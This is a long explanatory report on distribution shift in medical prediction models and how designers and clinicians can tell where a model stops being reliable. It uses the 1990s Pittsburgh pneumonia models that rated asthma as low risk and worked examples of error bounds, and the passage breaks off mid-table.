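# Distribution shift in medical AI: can users and designers tell where a system stops being reliable?

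## What it means for a medical AI system to be validated, and how conditions change

A medical AI system takes data about a patient and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or that an infection will lead within hours to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body. Most such systems are predictive models, which means that a computer derived the rule linking data to estimate from the records of earlier patients. Before clinicians rely on a model, its designers measure how often it is right. They test it on particular patients, with particular equipment and under the treatments in use at that time and place, so the accuracy they measure applies to those conditions. A difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Such a shift may leave accuracy intact or reduce it sharply.

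Both designers and users need to know where a medical AI system stops being reliable. In this report, designers are the people who build, train and validate a system, including the companies that sell it. Users are the clinicians who act on its output and the hospitals that buy, configure and oversee it.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Suppose a team wants a program that recognises skin cancer in photographs. It collects photographs of lesions (X), each paired with a biopsy result (Y). A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the known results as closely as possible. A close match on these pairs is weak evidence that the model will work on new photographs, because a flexible model can nearly memorise the pairs it was fitted to.

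The team holds some pairs back from training. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual division. The team fits the model to a training set, uses a validation set during training to check whether the model has begun to memorise, and leaves a test set untouched until training ends. If the team returns to the test set after each round of changes, information about it leaks into the design and gradually inflates the score.

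A clean test set gives a good estimate of how the model will do on further patients from the same source. It cannot expose anything that the training and test data share, and here the same clinics took both sets of pictures with the same cameras in the same years. People often call the two sets independent because no patient appears in both, but Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call that label a misnomer in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*.

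During the COVID-19 pandemic, radiographers usually X-rayed the sickest patients lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, and healthier patients standing, with the beam passing from back to front. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, point out that a model can then predict severity from the direction of the beam instead of from the lungs. Beam direction is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. A model that uses this shortcut also scores well on a test set from the same hospitals, because patients there are positioned the same way, but beam direction can't help it predict severity at a hospital that X-rays everyone lying down.

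External validation tests the finished model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. This gives much stronger evidence than testing on data from the same source, but only about the place and period tested. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single external study a "snapshot" of one population, with one set of measurements, at one time. They argue that even good results from tens of locations would not guarantee good results at the next.

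The word "validated" has several meanings. Programmers use a validation set to tune a model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, uses "validation" differently in its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers. There it means objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of "a specific intended use". The draft also warns that these two meanings conflict. Collins and colleagues worry that hospitals will take "validated" to mean approved, although many models that have been through a validation study performed poorly in it.

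### The measures of performance

ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its designers built it from the records of 5,909 patients from the years 1999 to 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use a later group of 894 women to show how the common measures behave. Of these women 434, or 49%, had a malignant tumour. Guidance often recommends more extensive surgery when the predicted risk is 10% or higher, and at that threshold the model sorted the women like this:

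| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or higher | 414 | 164 |
| Predicted risk below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both group people by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the prediction arrives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Of the 578 women the model flagged, 414 had cancer, or 72%. A clinician looking at a positive result needs this number, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

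The share of a test's positive results that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its positive results are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the same test flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so 9 of its 108 positive results are correct, or about 8%.

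Prevalence differs between hospitals that do similar work. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a study of 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients with an ovarian tumour at the specialist oncology centres had a malignant one, compared with 10% at the other centres.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the later group.

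The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. ADNEX ranked patients well but underestimated their risk: the later group had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX prediction were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at exactly 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for the surgery she needs. A report that gives only an AUC therefore leaves out much of what a user would want to know.

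### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Let P(X,Y) be the frequency of each combination of inputs X and outcome Y in a group of patients. Distribution shift is a difference in P(X,Y) between the patients whose data were used to develop a system and the patients it is used on. P(X,Y) equals both P(X) × P(Y|X) and P(Y) × P(X|Y), where the bar means "given". The paper *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for finding such differences, sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

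In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while a given input still implies the same outcome. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, and the same organs produce images with a different contrast. This can hurt a model even though the relation between image and disease is intact, because the model has only an approximation of that relation, fitted to the data it was trained on. Castro and colleagues note that nothing guarantees its behaviour on kinds of variation missing from the training set. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for reading retinal scans that worked on images from one machine but failed on images from another until its designers added a step that converted both to a common form.

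The scanner case also doesn't fit the definition exactly. If a grey patch indicates fluid on one machine and nothing on another, then P(Y|X) has changed as well. Castro and colleagues therefore treat a change of equipment as a separate category, acquisition shift, in which the anatomy stays the same and only its measurement changes.

Inputs often differ between datasets. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs. In each pair, between 18 and 29 of the 48 patient variables differed significantly on every summary statistic tried. With datasets that large, a statistically significant difference can be clinically trivial, so the count shows how often inputs shift but not how much accuracy suffers.

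Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), with the appearance of the disease, P(X|Y), unchanged. It happens when a hospital takes a model built on patients whom doctors had referred because they suspected the disease and uses it for screening, where few people are ill. In the calculation above, only prevalence changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a positive result equal the odds before it multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in that example. At 10% prevalence, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. At 1%, they go from 1:99 to 1:11, or 8%.

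A hospital that knows its own prevalence can use the same rule to recompute the risks without retraining the system. If it doesn't know its prevalence, or doesn't think to ask, it will keep reading a risk of 50% when the true risk is 8%. Across 30 image-classification tasks, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that these shifts led to poor calibration, badly placed decision thresholds, and development scores that no longer reflected performance in use.

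Moving a system from referral to screening usually changes more than prevalence. Challen and colleagues considered a skin-cancer model trained only on images of lesions that a clinic had chosen to biopsy. They expected both the patients' risk and the appearance of the lesions to be different in the general population. Bayes' rule cannot correct for the difference in appearance.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same inputs imply a different outcome. New treatments cause this kind of shift. Huang and colleagues describe a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and was trained only on data from before vaccination. Once most patients are vaccinated, the same X-ray goes with a much lower chance of dying, and the model would "dangerously overestimate" the risk. The pneumonia models depended on treatment in a similar way, scoring asthma as low risk because patients with asthma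 had received quicker and more intensive care. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to detect from the inputs, because they may all look exactly as they did in the training set.

### Validated context, intended use and operating bounds

There are at least three ways to describe where a medical AI system works. The validated context is the set of patients, equipment, treatments, working practices and dates for which someone has measured the system's performance. The intended use is the purpose and the patients for which the designer says the system may be used. The operating bounds are the limits of the conditions in which the system performs acceptably, whether or not anyone has found those limits.

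The maker of a hypothetical program for detecting diabetic eye disease states that it is for adults with diabetes, and has tested it at four hospitals using cameras from two manufacturers. A fifth hospital uses a camera from a third manufacturer. Its patients fall within the intended use but outside the validated context. Whether they fall within the operating bounds depends on how the program performs with that camera, which nobody will know until it is measured.

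Using a system outside the conditions it was trained in is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove that it will fail. The second retinal scanner lay outside the operating bounds of the system as first built. But Challen and colleagues also mention an early-warning model for sepsis that was trained on intensive-care patients and then passed a test in a community hospital, a rather different setting.

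A patient can also be within the validated context but outside the operating bounds, because measured accuracy is an average. If 20 of 1,000 test patients have a rare form of a disease and the model gets all 20 wrong, those errors lower its overall accuracy by two percentage points, which few readers of the report would notice.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the same distinctions for a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the stated domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model can also misread signs that are well covered by the data, because the settings that gave the best overall score reduced accuracy on those signs. A clearer statement of use can prevent only the first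 of these failures.

### Stated limits on the road and in the clinic

Automated driving has a formal way of stating a system's limits in advance, called the operational design domain. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can cover weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

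Besides a statement of operating conditions, safety guidance from the University of York requires that the vehicle detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, by handing control to a driver or minimizing risk in some other way. The car can detect changes in many of the listed conditions because it has a clock, a speedometer and a satellite receiver.

Engineers have proposed the same for AI in general. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that auditors cannot assess the risk of a system with no defined operating envelope, especially a general-purpose model. For clinical prediction, *From principles to practice* (2026) lists what a stated scope should contain, including the eligible population, the input variables, the period the prediction covers, the decision threshold and the rules for retesting the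 model.

A designer can fill in such a list, but making it complete is not fully possible even for roads, because no one can list every driving situation, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). Clinics add further difficulties. A family doctor's practice, an operating theatre and a hospital pharmacy are very different environments, according to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*. The university's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment* recommends that designers describe work as staff actually do it, which can differ from the protocol.

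Many of the conditions that matter are not among the system's inputs. A patient's record has no field for whether local doctors tend to refer early or late, or for how thoroughly a particular doctor asks a question. In a 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues looked at 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals who recorded, among other things, whether each woman was on hormonal therapy. About a fifth of the variation in that yes-or-no answer came from which clinician had asked. Some clinicians recorded almost no users and others close to 20%, and a follow-up survey found that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A hospital could therefore meet every condition in a model's written scope and still give the model data that differ from what its designers had.

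### What designers can find out and what users can see

In 2019, Challen and colleagues warned clinical-safety readers that a doctor usually notices an unfamiliar kind of case and proceeds with caution, whereas a machine-learning system can be poor at detecting a relevant change of context and continue to make wrong predictions with the same confidence. They recommended that a system withhold a prediction when its confidence is low or an input is unlike its training data, which is now called abstention, but added that not every algorithm produces an estimate of confidence. Their paper analyses hazards but does not measure how often they occur. Later results support part of their analysis. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes an international contest in which the best skin-lesion algorithm's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy over the separate diagnoses, fell from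 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on more varied images, with particular difficulty on diagnoses absent from training.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for a system that keeps making predictions, with no warning, after the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Designers have the training data and the model, and can run as many tests as their resources allow, but they do not have data from next year's patients or from hospitals that have yet to buy the product. Deployment does not automatically show how well the system works for them. Castro and colleagues point out that images arriving after deployment come without a confirmed diagnosis, which makes accuracy difficult, and sometimes impossible, to compute.

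Clinicians and hospital managers know things that the designers do not, such as that the scanner was replaced in March or that the ward has a new protocol for antibiotics. But they rarely know whether the training data included images from the new scanner, and a risk of 12% looks the same on the screen whether or not the model has any basis for it. A busy clinician may also accept the figure without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. So a designer may have measured a limit that users never hear about, and a nurse may know about the change that made the model unreliable but have no reason to connect it with the model's errors.

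## The pneumonia models that scored asthma as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh found that their models of pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was dangerous because the plan was to treat low-risk patients at home, but no clinician had yet relied on the models. Four papers and a conference abstract, dated between 1995 and 2017, describe what data the team had, what it knew about the data's limits, and how it found the pattern.

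### Hospital data for a decision about home care

The team was part of a project on cost-effective health care that brought together pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and treating it cost over $3 billion. A model that identified patients who could safely stay at home would save money and prevent unnecessary admissions.

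Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight such models. They used a commercial database of patients discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. From it they selected 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom had died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 items of information about each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood results, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

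All eight models performed well, and about equally so. The team counted deaths among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% had died, and the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the range the team examined. The test was fairly clean. Its main flaw, which Cooper and colleagues disclosed, was that the designers of the logistic regression had looked at all 14,199 patients when they chose its candidate variables.

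The inputs already differed a little from what an emergency department doctor would have when deciding whether to admit a patient. For each finding, the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, and the doctor has to decide long before then.

### The rule, and why the team dropped the neural network

One of the eight methods was a rule learner, which produces rules that people can read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* and print two of its rules. One rates patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk, and the other rates patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk.

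*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the asthma rule, which says that patients with pneumonia and a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 paper. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, recalls in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), that the rule learner produced the rule one night and that the team asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably true. According to the 2015 paper, patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

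The neural network was the most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Nobody could interpret it, but the team assumed it had learned the same asthma pattern because it was trained on the same data. They knew several ways to remove that problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but couldn't find out what else might be wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending pregnant women home. The team chose models that people could interpret, such as logistic regression, over the network.

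No hospital sent asthma patients home because of the network, although some retellings imply that one did. Caruana writes that the team "didn't field the neural net", and none of the papers reports that it harmed a patient.

### What the designers had already written down

The asthma rule surprised the team, yet two of the team's papers describe the general limit behind it. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that the database held only patients admitted to hospital, so a model fitted to it learned the risk of dying in hospital. They therefore renamed the model's two outputs from "outpatient therapy" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk". They wrote that anyone who used such a model to send people home would be assuming that patients at low risk of dying in hospital would be at no higher risk at home.

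Cooper and colleagues spelled out the same assumption in 1997. They wrote that the ideal data for accuracy would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home. They considered such a trial unethical because it would probably leave some severely ill people at home who would have done better in hospital. They suggested instead randomising which doctors saw the model's predictions, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

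The designers therefore knew that they had validated the models only on hospital patients and intended to use them to choose patients to treat at home, but they did not know for which patients the difference would matter. The warning "Our data contain only inpatients" applies equally to a healthy 30-year-old with a mild fever and to one with severe asthma, so a doctor can do little with it. The readable rule pointed to one group for whom the assumption looked false.

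### Treatment dependence

A short calculation shows how the assumption can fail. Take all past patients with the same recorded findings, x. Doctors gave some of them one treatment and some another. The share who died is

P(death | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

where the sum runs over the treatments t. P(t | x) is the share of these patients to whom doctors gave treatment t, and P(death | x, t) is the death rate among the patients who received it. A model fitted to the records estimates the left-hand side. Its prediction is an average of the risks under each treatment, weighted by how often past doctors chose that treatment. If doctors start to choose differently, the average changes, even if the patients and the disease stay the same. This is treatment dependence: the predicted outcome holds only while doctors go on treating such patients as they did in the period that the data cover.

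In an example with invented numbers, 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they are treated in intensive care, and 25% die if they are sent home. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die in hospital. If doctors sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the hospital's records show a 5% death rate for asthma patients. A model fitted to those records ranks them as lower risk than other patients, which is correct for the care they received. If the hospital then sends them home because of that ranking, 25% die instead of 5%.

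Asthma can look protective even if doctors don't all make the same choice. If 10% of the asthma patients had stayed at home, their overall death rate would have been 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, which is still below 11%. In this example, asthma looks protective as long as more than 70% of asthma patients go to intensive care. When some patients did stay at home, an analyst can separate the records by treatment and see how those patients fared, though the comparison misleads if doctors kept only the healthiest at home. A database of inpatients, like the one in Pittsburgh, includes no patients treated at home, so it doesn't show their 25% death rate.

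A held-out test does not reveal the problem, because the same doctors treated the test patients the same way. The table shows the results of applying three models to 100 asthma patients from the invented test set.

| Model | Deaths predicted | Deaths in the test set | Deaths if all 100 go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the records | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Ignores asthma | about 11 | 5 | 25 |
| Correct for home care | 25 | 5 | 25 |

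On the test set, the first model is perfectly calibrated, and the third looks worst because it predicts five times too many deaths. For the decision the hospital wants to make, the third model is best and the first is worst. More test patients would only make the 5% figure more precise. The first model would also do better in external validation if doctors at the second hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The error would appear only once doctors acted on the predictions, so using the model would itself cause a concept shift.

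Whether the first model is wrong depends on its purpose. Caruana describes an insurer that wants to forecast deaths to set its prices. As long as doctors keep treating asthma patients aggressively, the low risk estimate gives the insurer a better forecast than a higher one would. So the same model can be within its operating bounds when an insurer uses it to forecast deaths and outside them when a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit.

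### The 2015 reanalysis

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients, with the same division into training and test sets, and fitted a newer kind of model that people can read. A generalised additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The baseline risk in these data, a little over 10%, corresponds to about −2.2. Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so a designer can graph it and read off what a given value contributes to the log-odds. For instance, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, raising an otherwise average patient's risk from about 10% to about 23%. The version in the 2015 paper also has ten terms that each depend on a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. With 46 inputs, the whole model can be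 shown in 56 graphs.

Its AUC on the test set was 0.857. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and random forests and boosted trees, which people cannot easily interpret, reached 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but the team gave up no accuracy to get a model it could inspect.

The new model had the same asthma pattern. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease, and patients with a history of chest pain, as less likely to die. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that such patients get care earlier and get more of it, and recommended further investigation before anyone changed those terms. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, so that pattern had gone unnoticed for two decades. (Caruana's 2017 abstract names heart disease as the third condition, where the paper has chronic lung disease.)

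Because the contributions add up, a designer can correct one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The fitting method centres every term on zero across the training patients, so removing one leaves the average prediction unchanged.

The first repair corresponds roughly to the second row of the table above. The edited model no longer treats asthma as protective, but it still assigns an asthma patient a risk of about 11%, less than half the hypothetical risk at home. For the second repair, an expert has to estimate how much asthma raises the risk, because this can't be calculated from inpatient data.

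Caruana recommends keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the finished model, rather than deleting them before fitting. If a variable is missing, the model can attribute part of its effect to variables correlated with it. Wheezing was among the 46 inputs, so a model without an asthma column could have learned that wheezing lowers the risk.

### Reading a model to find its limits

The case has become an argument for models that people can read, and it partly supports that argument. The rule learner and the logistic regression were both readable, and both still learned that asthma lowers the risk. Readability did let people see the error. In the logistic regression, asthma had a negative weight, which the team could correct by changing one number.

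Reading a model can also expose limits unrelated to treatment. In the 2015 model, the graph for heart rate was high at both ends but gave almost no information about patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range in which most healthy people fall. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. A hospital that entered ordinary readings, such as 80, would be giving the model values that were absent from its training data. The 1997 paper had already described this coding in a note to its list of variables, but as with the inpatient assumption, an odd-looking result made its importance clear.

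A reader, though, notices only effects that look wrong. Asthma stood out because its effect was the opposite of what doctors expected. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 12% of patients with diabetes die when treated in hospital and 30% when treated at home, while 11% of other patients die when treated in hospital. The model shows diabetes raising the risk slightly. Doctors expect diabetes to raise it, so they are unlikely to ask whether the rise is large enough. Using this prediction to decide who can be treated at home would be as dangerous as using the one for asthma, but nothing on the graph looks odd.

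Readers may notice a pattern in a model and still be unable to explain it. In the 2015 model, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump. They wonder whether the second arises because doctors treat people over 85 differently or is an artefact of the fitting. They say the model cannot show which explanation is right, because it is based on correlations.

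How well people can check a model also depends on how much there is to read. The rule learner began with 738 rules and produced final sets of 90 to 427. The 2015 paper also describes a model with more than 4,000 terms that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues examined the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, and did not try to go through all the terms.

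*Expert-augmented machine learning* describes a later, more systematic reading of a model's rules. Researchers derived 126 rules for predicting hospital deaths from the records of intensive-care patients, then asked 15 clinicians online to judge how risky each rule's group of patients was compared with patients overall. The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. The researchers then studied the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most, and found one miscoded variable and one hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that had distorted the apparent risk. This is good evidence that reading can find real faults, but it doesn't show how many remain among the rules on which the clinicians and the data agreed. The diabetes example above would be a fault of that kind.

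Designers can also test a model that they cannot read if they already suspect a problem. They can enter the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two predictions. The Pittsburgh team could have confirmed in this way that its network rated asthma as protective, although none of the papers mentions such a check. But the team would have had to suspect asthma first, and it came to do so through the rule learner.

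### How good is the evidence for the intensive-care explanation?

The 2015 paper presents the explanation as fact, but gives no figures for it and cites no study. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention it. None of the 46 variables records whether a patient went to intensive care, so no one could have confirmed it from the models. In Caruana's more cautious 2017 account, the doctors say that most of these patients were "probably" admitted immediately, and "possibly" to intensive care. Another cause the account gives is that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

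The same pattern has appeared in other data. Between 2002 and 2010, Swiss hospitals admitted 2,700 adults with pneumonia whose only chronic lung disease was asthma. Of these, 1.4% died in hospital, compared with 4.8% of patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the lung disease most common in smokers, also died slightly less often than their matched counterparts (5.8% against 6.7%). The asthma rule was therefore probably not specific to American hospitals in the 1980s. But the Swiss records do not include admission to intensive care either, so they cannot be used to explain the difference.

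A smaller study with more clinical detail, *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014), found no such advantage. It followed 4,079 pneumonia patients in Spain over 12 years, of whom 139 had asthma. The asthma patients died about as often as the others and needed ventilators about as often. If the intensive-care explanation held there, one might expect more ventilator use among asthma patients, since that is the only measure of intensive treatment in the study's summary. However, the comparison of deaths is weak because, at a death rate of 5%, a group of 139 would contain about seven deaths, too few to distinguish a halved risk from an unchanged one.

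In Terraneo and colleagues' study, the asthma patients were also nine years younger on average than the other patients (57 against 66), and younger people survive pneumonia more often. Age could account for part of the original rule, which compared asthma patients with everyone else. It is a weaker explanation for the asthma term in the 2015 model, which has a separate term for age, and it cannot explain the Swiss figures, because researchers matched those patients by age.

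The Spanish asthma patients also had milder pneumonia when they were admitted. They may have come to hospital sooner, as Caruana suggests, or doctors may admit people with asthma as a precaution when they would send others with the same infection home. Inhaled steroids, which more than half of the asthma patients used, may also have helped, but Terraneo and colleagues found no difference in outcome between those who used them regularly and those who did not.

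The effect of using the models in a hospital would have depended on which explanation is right. If intensive care was saving the asthma patients, sending them home would have killed some of them. If doctors were admitting people with asthma whose pneumonia was mild, many of those patients might have recovered at home, and a low predicted risk would have been roughly right. The published evidence does not show which was happening. The team's decision was still sensible, because its data could not show this either, and wrongly trusting the low risk scores would have killed patients.

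### The follow-up study that included outpatients

In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported the further work promised in the 1997 paper, using data from patients treated both in hospital and at home. The data covered 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, enrolled between 1991 and 1994. The team trained 11 models on 1,601 of these patients and tested them on the other 686.

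They also changed what the models predicted, from death alone to "dire outcomes", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. This makes the outcome depend less on treatment. A patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care now counted as a bad outcome, whereas the earlier models counted the same patient as a survivor. If doctors sent a patient to intensive care as a precaution and the patient did well, that still counted as a good outcome.

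The best model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.863. At the threshold the team examined, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, of whom 5 (1.8%) had a dire outcome. On these figures, the network would have sent more people home with no loss of safety.

However, the comparison still assumes that the 132 of the 394 patients whom doctors treated in hospital would have had the same outcomes at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether they would have. If two more of the 132 had come to harm at home, the network's rate would have risen to 7 in 394, or 1.8%, the same as the doctors'.

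In 1997 the team had also planned to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment, but the 2005 models did not do this. Their inputs describe the patient before the admission decision and do not include where doctors then treated the patient. The inputs included asthma and any stay in intensive care for asthma during the previous year, but the paper gives no separate result for asthma patients. Nobody reported whether the pattern that had kept the first network from being used was also present in the second.

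The 2005 paper does cite one experiment that avoids the assumption. In a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, doctors who could see the output of a model that predicted deaths used fewer hospital resources, and their patients' well-being did not suffer. The trial comes close to the test the team proposed in 1997, because it measured what happened after doctors changed their decisions. The result is reassuring about the patients as a whole, but a small group such as people with asthma could have done worse without changing it much. The 2005 paper does not report how they fared.

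The Pittsburgh case is limited evidence about medical AI in general because it is a single project and the problem was discovered partly by luck. The team happened to fit a readable model to the same data as the network, and it produced a rule that happened to look wrong to doctors. A team that had fitted only the network would have had the same good test results and no rule to ask about, so the case can't be used to estimate how common such patterns are. No clinician ever used the network, so we also don't know whether a doctor who saw a low risk score for a patient with asthma would have questioned it.

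## What theory says can be known about a model's limits before it is used

The Pittsburgh team found the asthma pattern because a readable model happened to show it. But some limits are mathematically impossible to find from the same data, however well designers analyze it. The limits they can find before a model is used depend on what data they have and what they are willing to assume about the new setting.

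### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect an infection from one blood marker, which is either raised or normal. The numbers are invented, and the hospital's 1,000 training patients divide like this:

| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Marker raised | 160 | 40 |
| Marker normal | 40 | 760 |

The model flags everyone with a raised marker, so it is wrong about 80 patients, or 8%. A clinic in another city wants to use it. Half of the clinic's patients have a raised marker, compared with 20% at the hospital.

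In what we can call the unchanged world, a marker result means the same at the clinic as at the hospital. In both places, 80% of patients with a raised marker and 5% of those with a normal one have the infection. Among 1,000 clinic patients, the model gives 100 false alarms and misses 25 infections, an error rate of 12.5%.

In the drug world, many of the clinic's patients take a drug that raises the marker in people without the infection. Only 20% of patients with a raised marker have the infection. The model now gives 400 false alarms and misses 25 infections, an error rate of 42.5%.

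The hospital never prescribed the drug, so its records are identical in the two worlds. Any calculation on those records gives the same answer in both, so the designers cannot use them to work out which world the clinic is in, even with more hospital patients or a more sophisticated model. The clinic's marker results do not help either, because half of them are raised in each world. The designers could distinguish the two worlds using confirmed diagnoses from the clinic. If the clinic checked 20 patients with a raised marker, it would find about 16 infections in the unchanged world and about 4 in the drug world.

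Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general limit on systems that return a list of possible diagnoses. They construct two populations with the same training data and inputs but different cut-offs for putting a diagnosis on the list. Without outcomes from the new population, a system can be safe in both only by returning needlessly long lists in one of them.

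### A bound on the error at a new site

The best-known theoretical result on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the setting that supplied the training data the source, and the new setting the target. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, their bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

It applies to any model chosen from a fixed family of limited complexity. In the example, the family has four rules: flag patients with a raised marker, flag patients with a normal marker, flag everyone, or flag no one.

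The source error is the model's error at the hospital, 8%.

The distance d measures how differently the inputs are distributed at the hospital and the clinic. To calculate it, designers take each pair of rules in the family and work out how often the two rules disagree at each site. The largest gap between the two sites' rates, across all pairs, is ½d. "Flag raised markers" and "flag no one" disagree on 20% of the hospital's patients and 50% of the clinic's. That gap of 30 percentage points is the largest for any pair, so it equals ½d. Designers can do this calculation without any diagnoses. With complicated models, they can approximate a similar distance by training a second program to tell hospital records from clinic records. The better the program does, the further apart the two sets of records are.

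The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of hospital error and clinic error that any single rule in the family can achieve. In the unchanged world, flagging patients with raised markers is the best rule, so λ is 8% + 12.5% = 20.5%. In the drug world, flagging no one is the best rule, so λ is 20% + 12.5% = 32.5%.

| | Unchanged world | Drug world |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 8% | 8% |
| Input distance, ½d | 30% | 30% |
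| λ | 20.5% | 32.5% |
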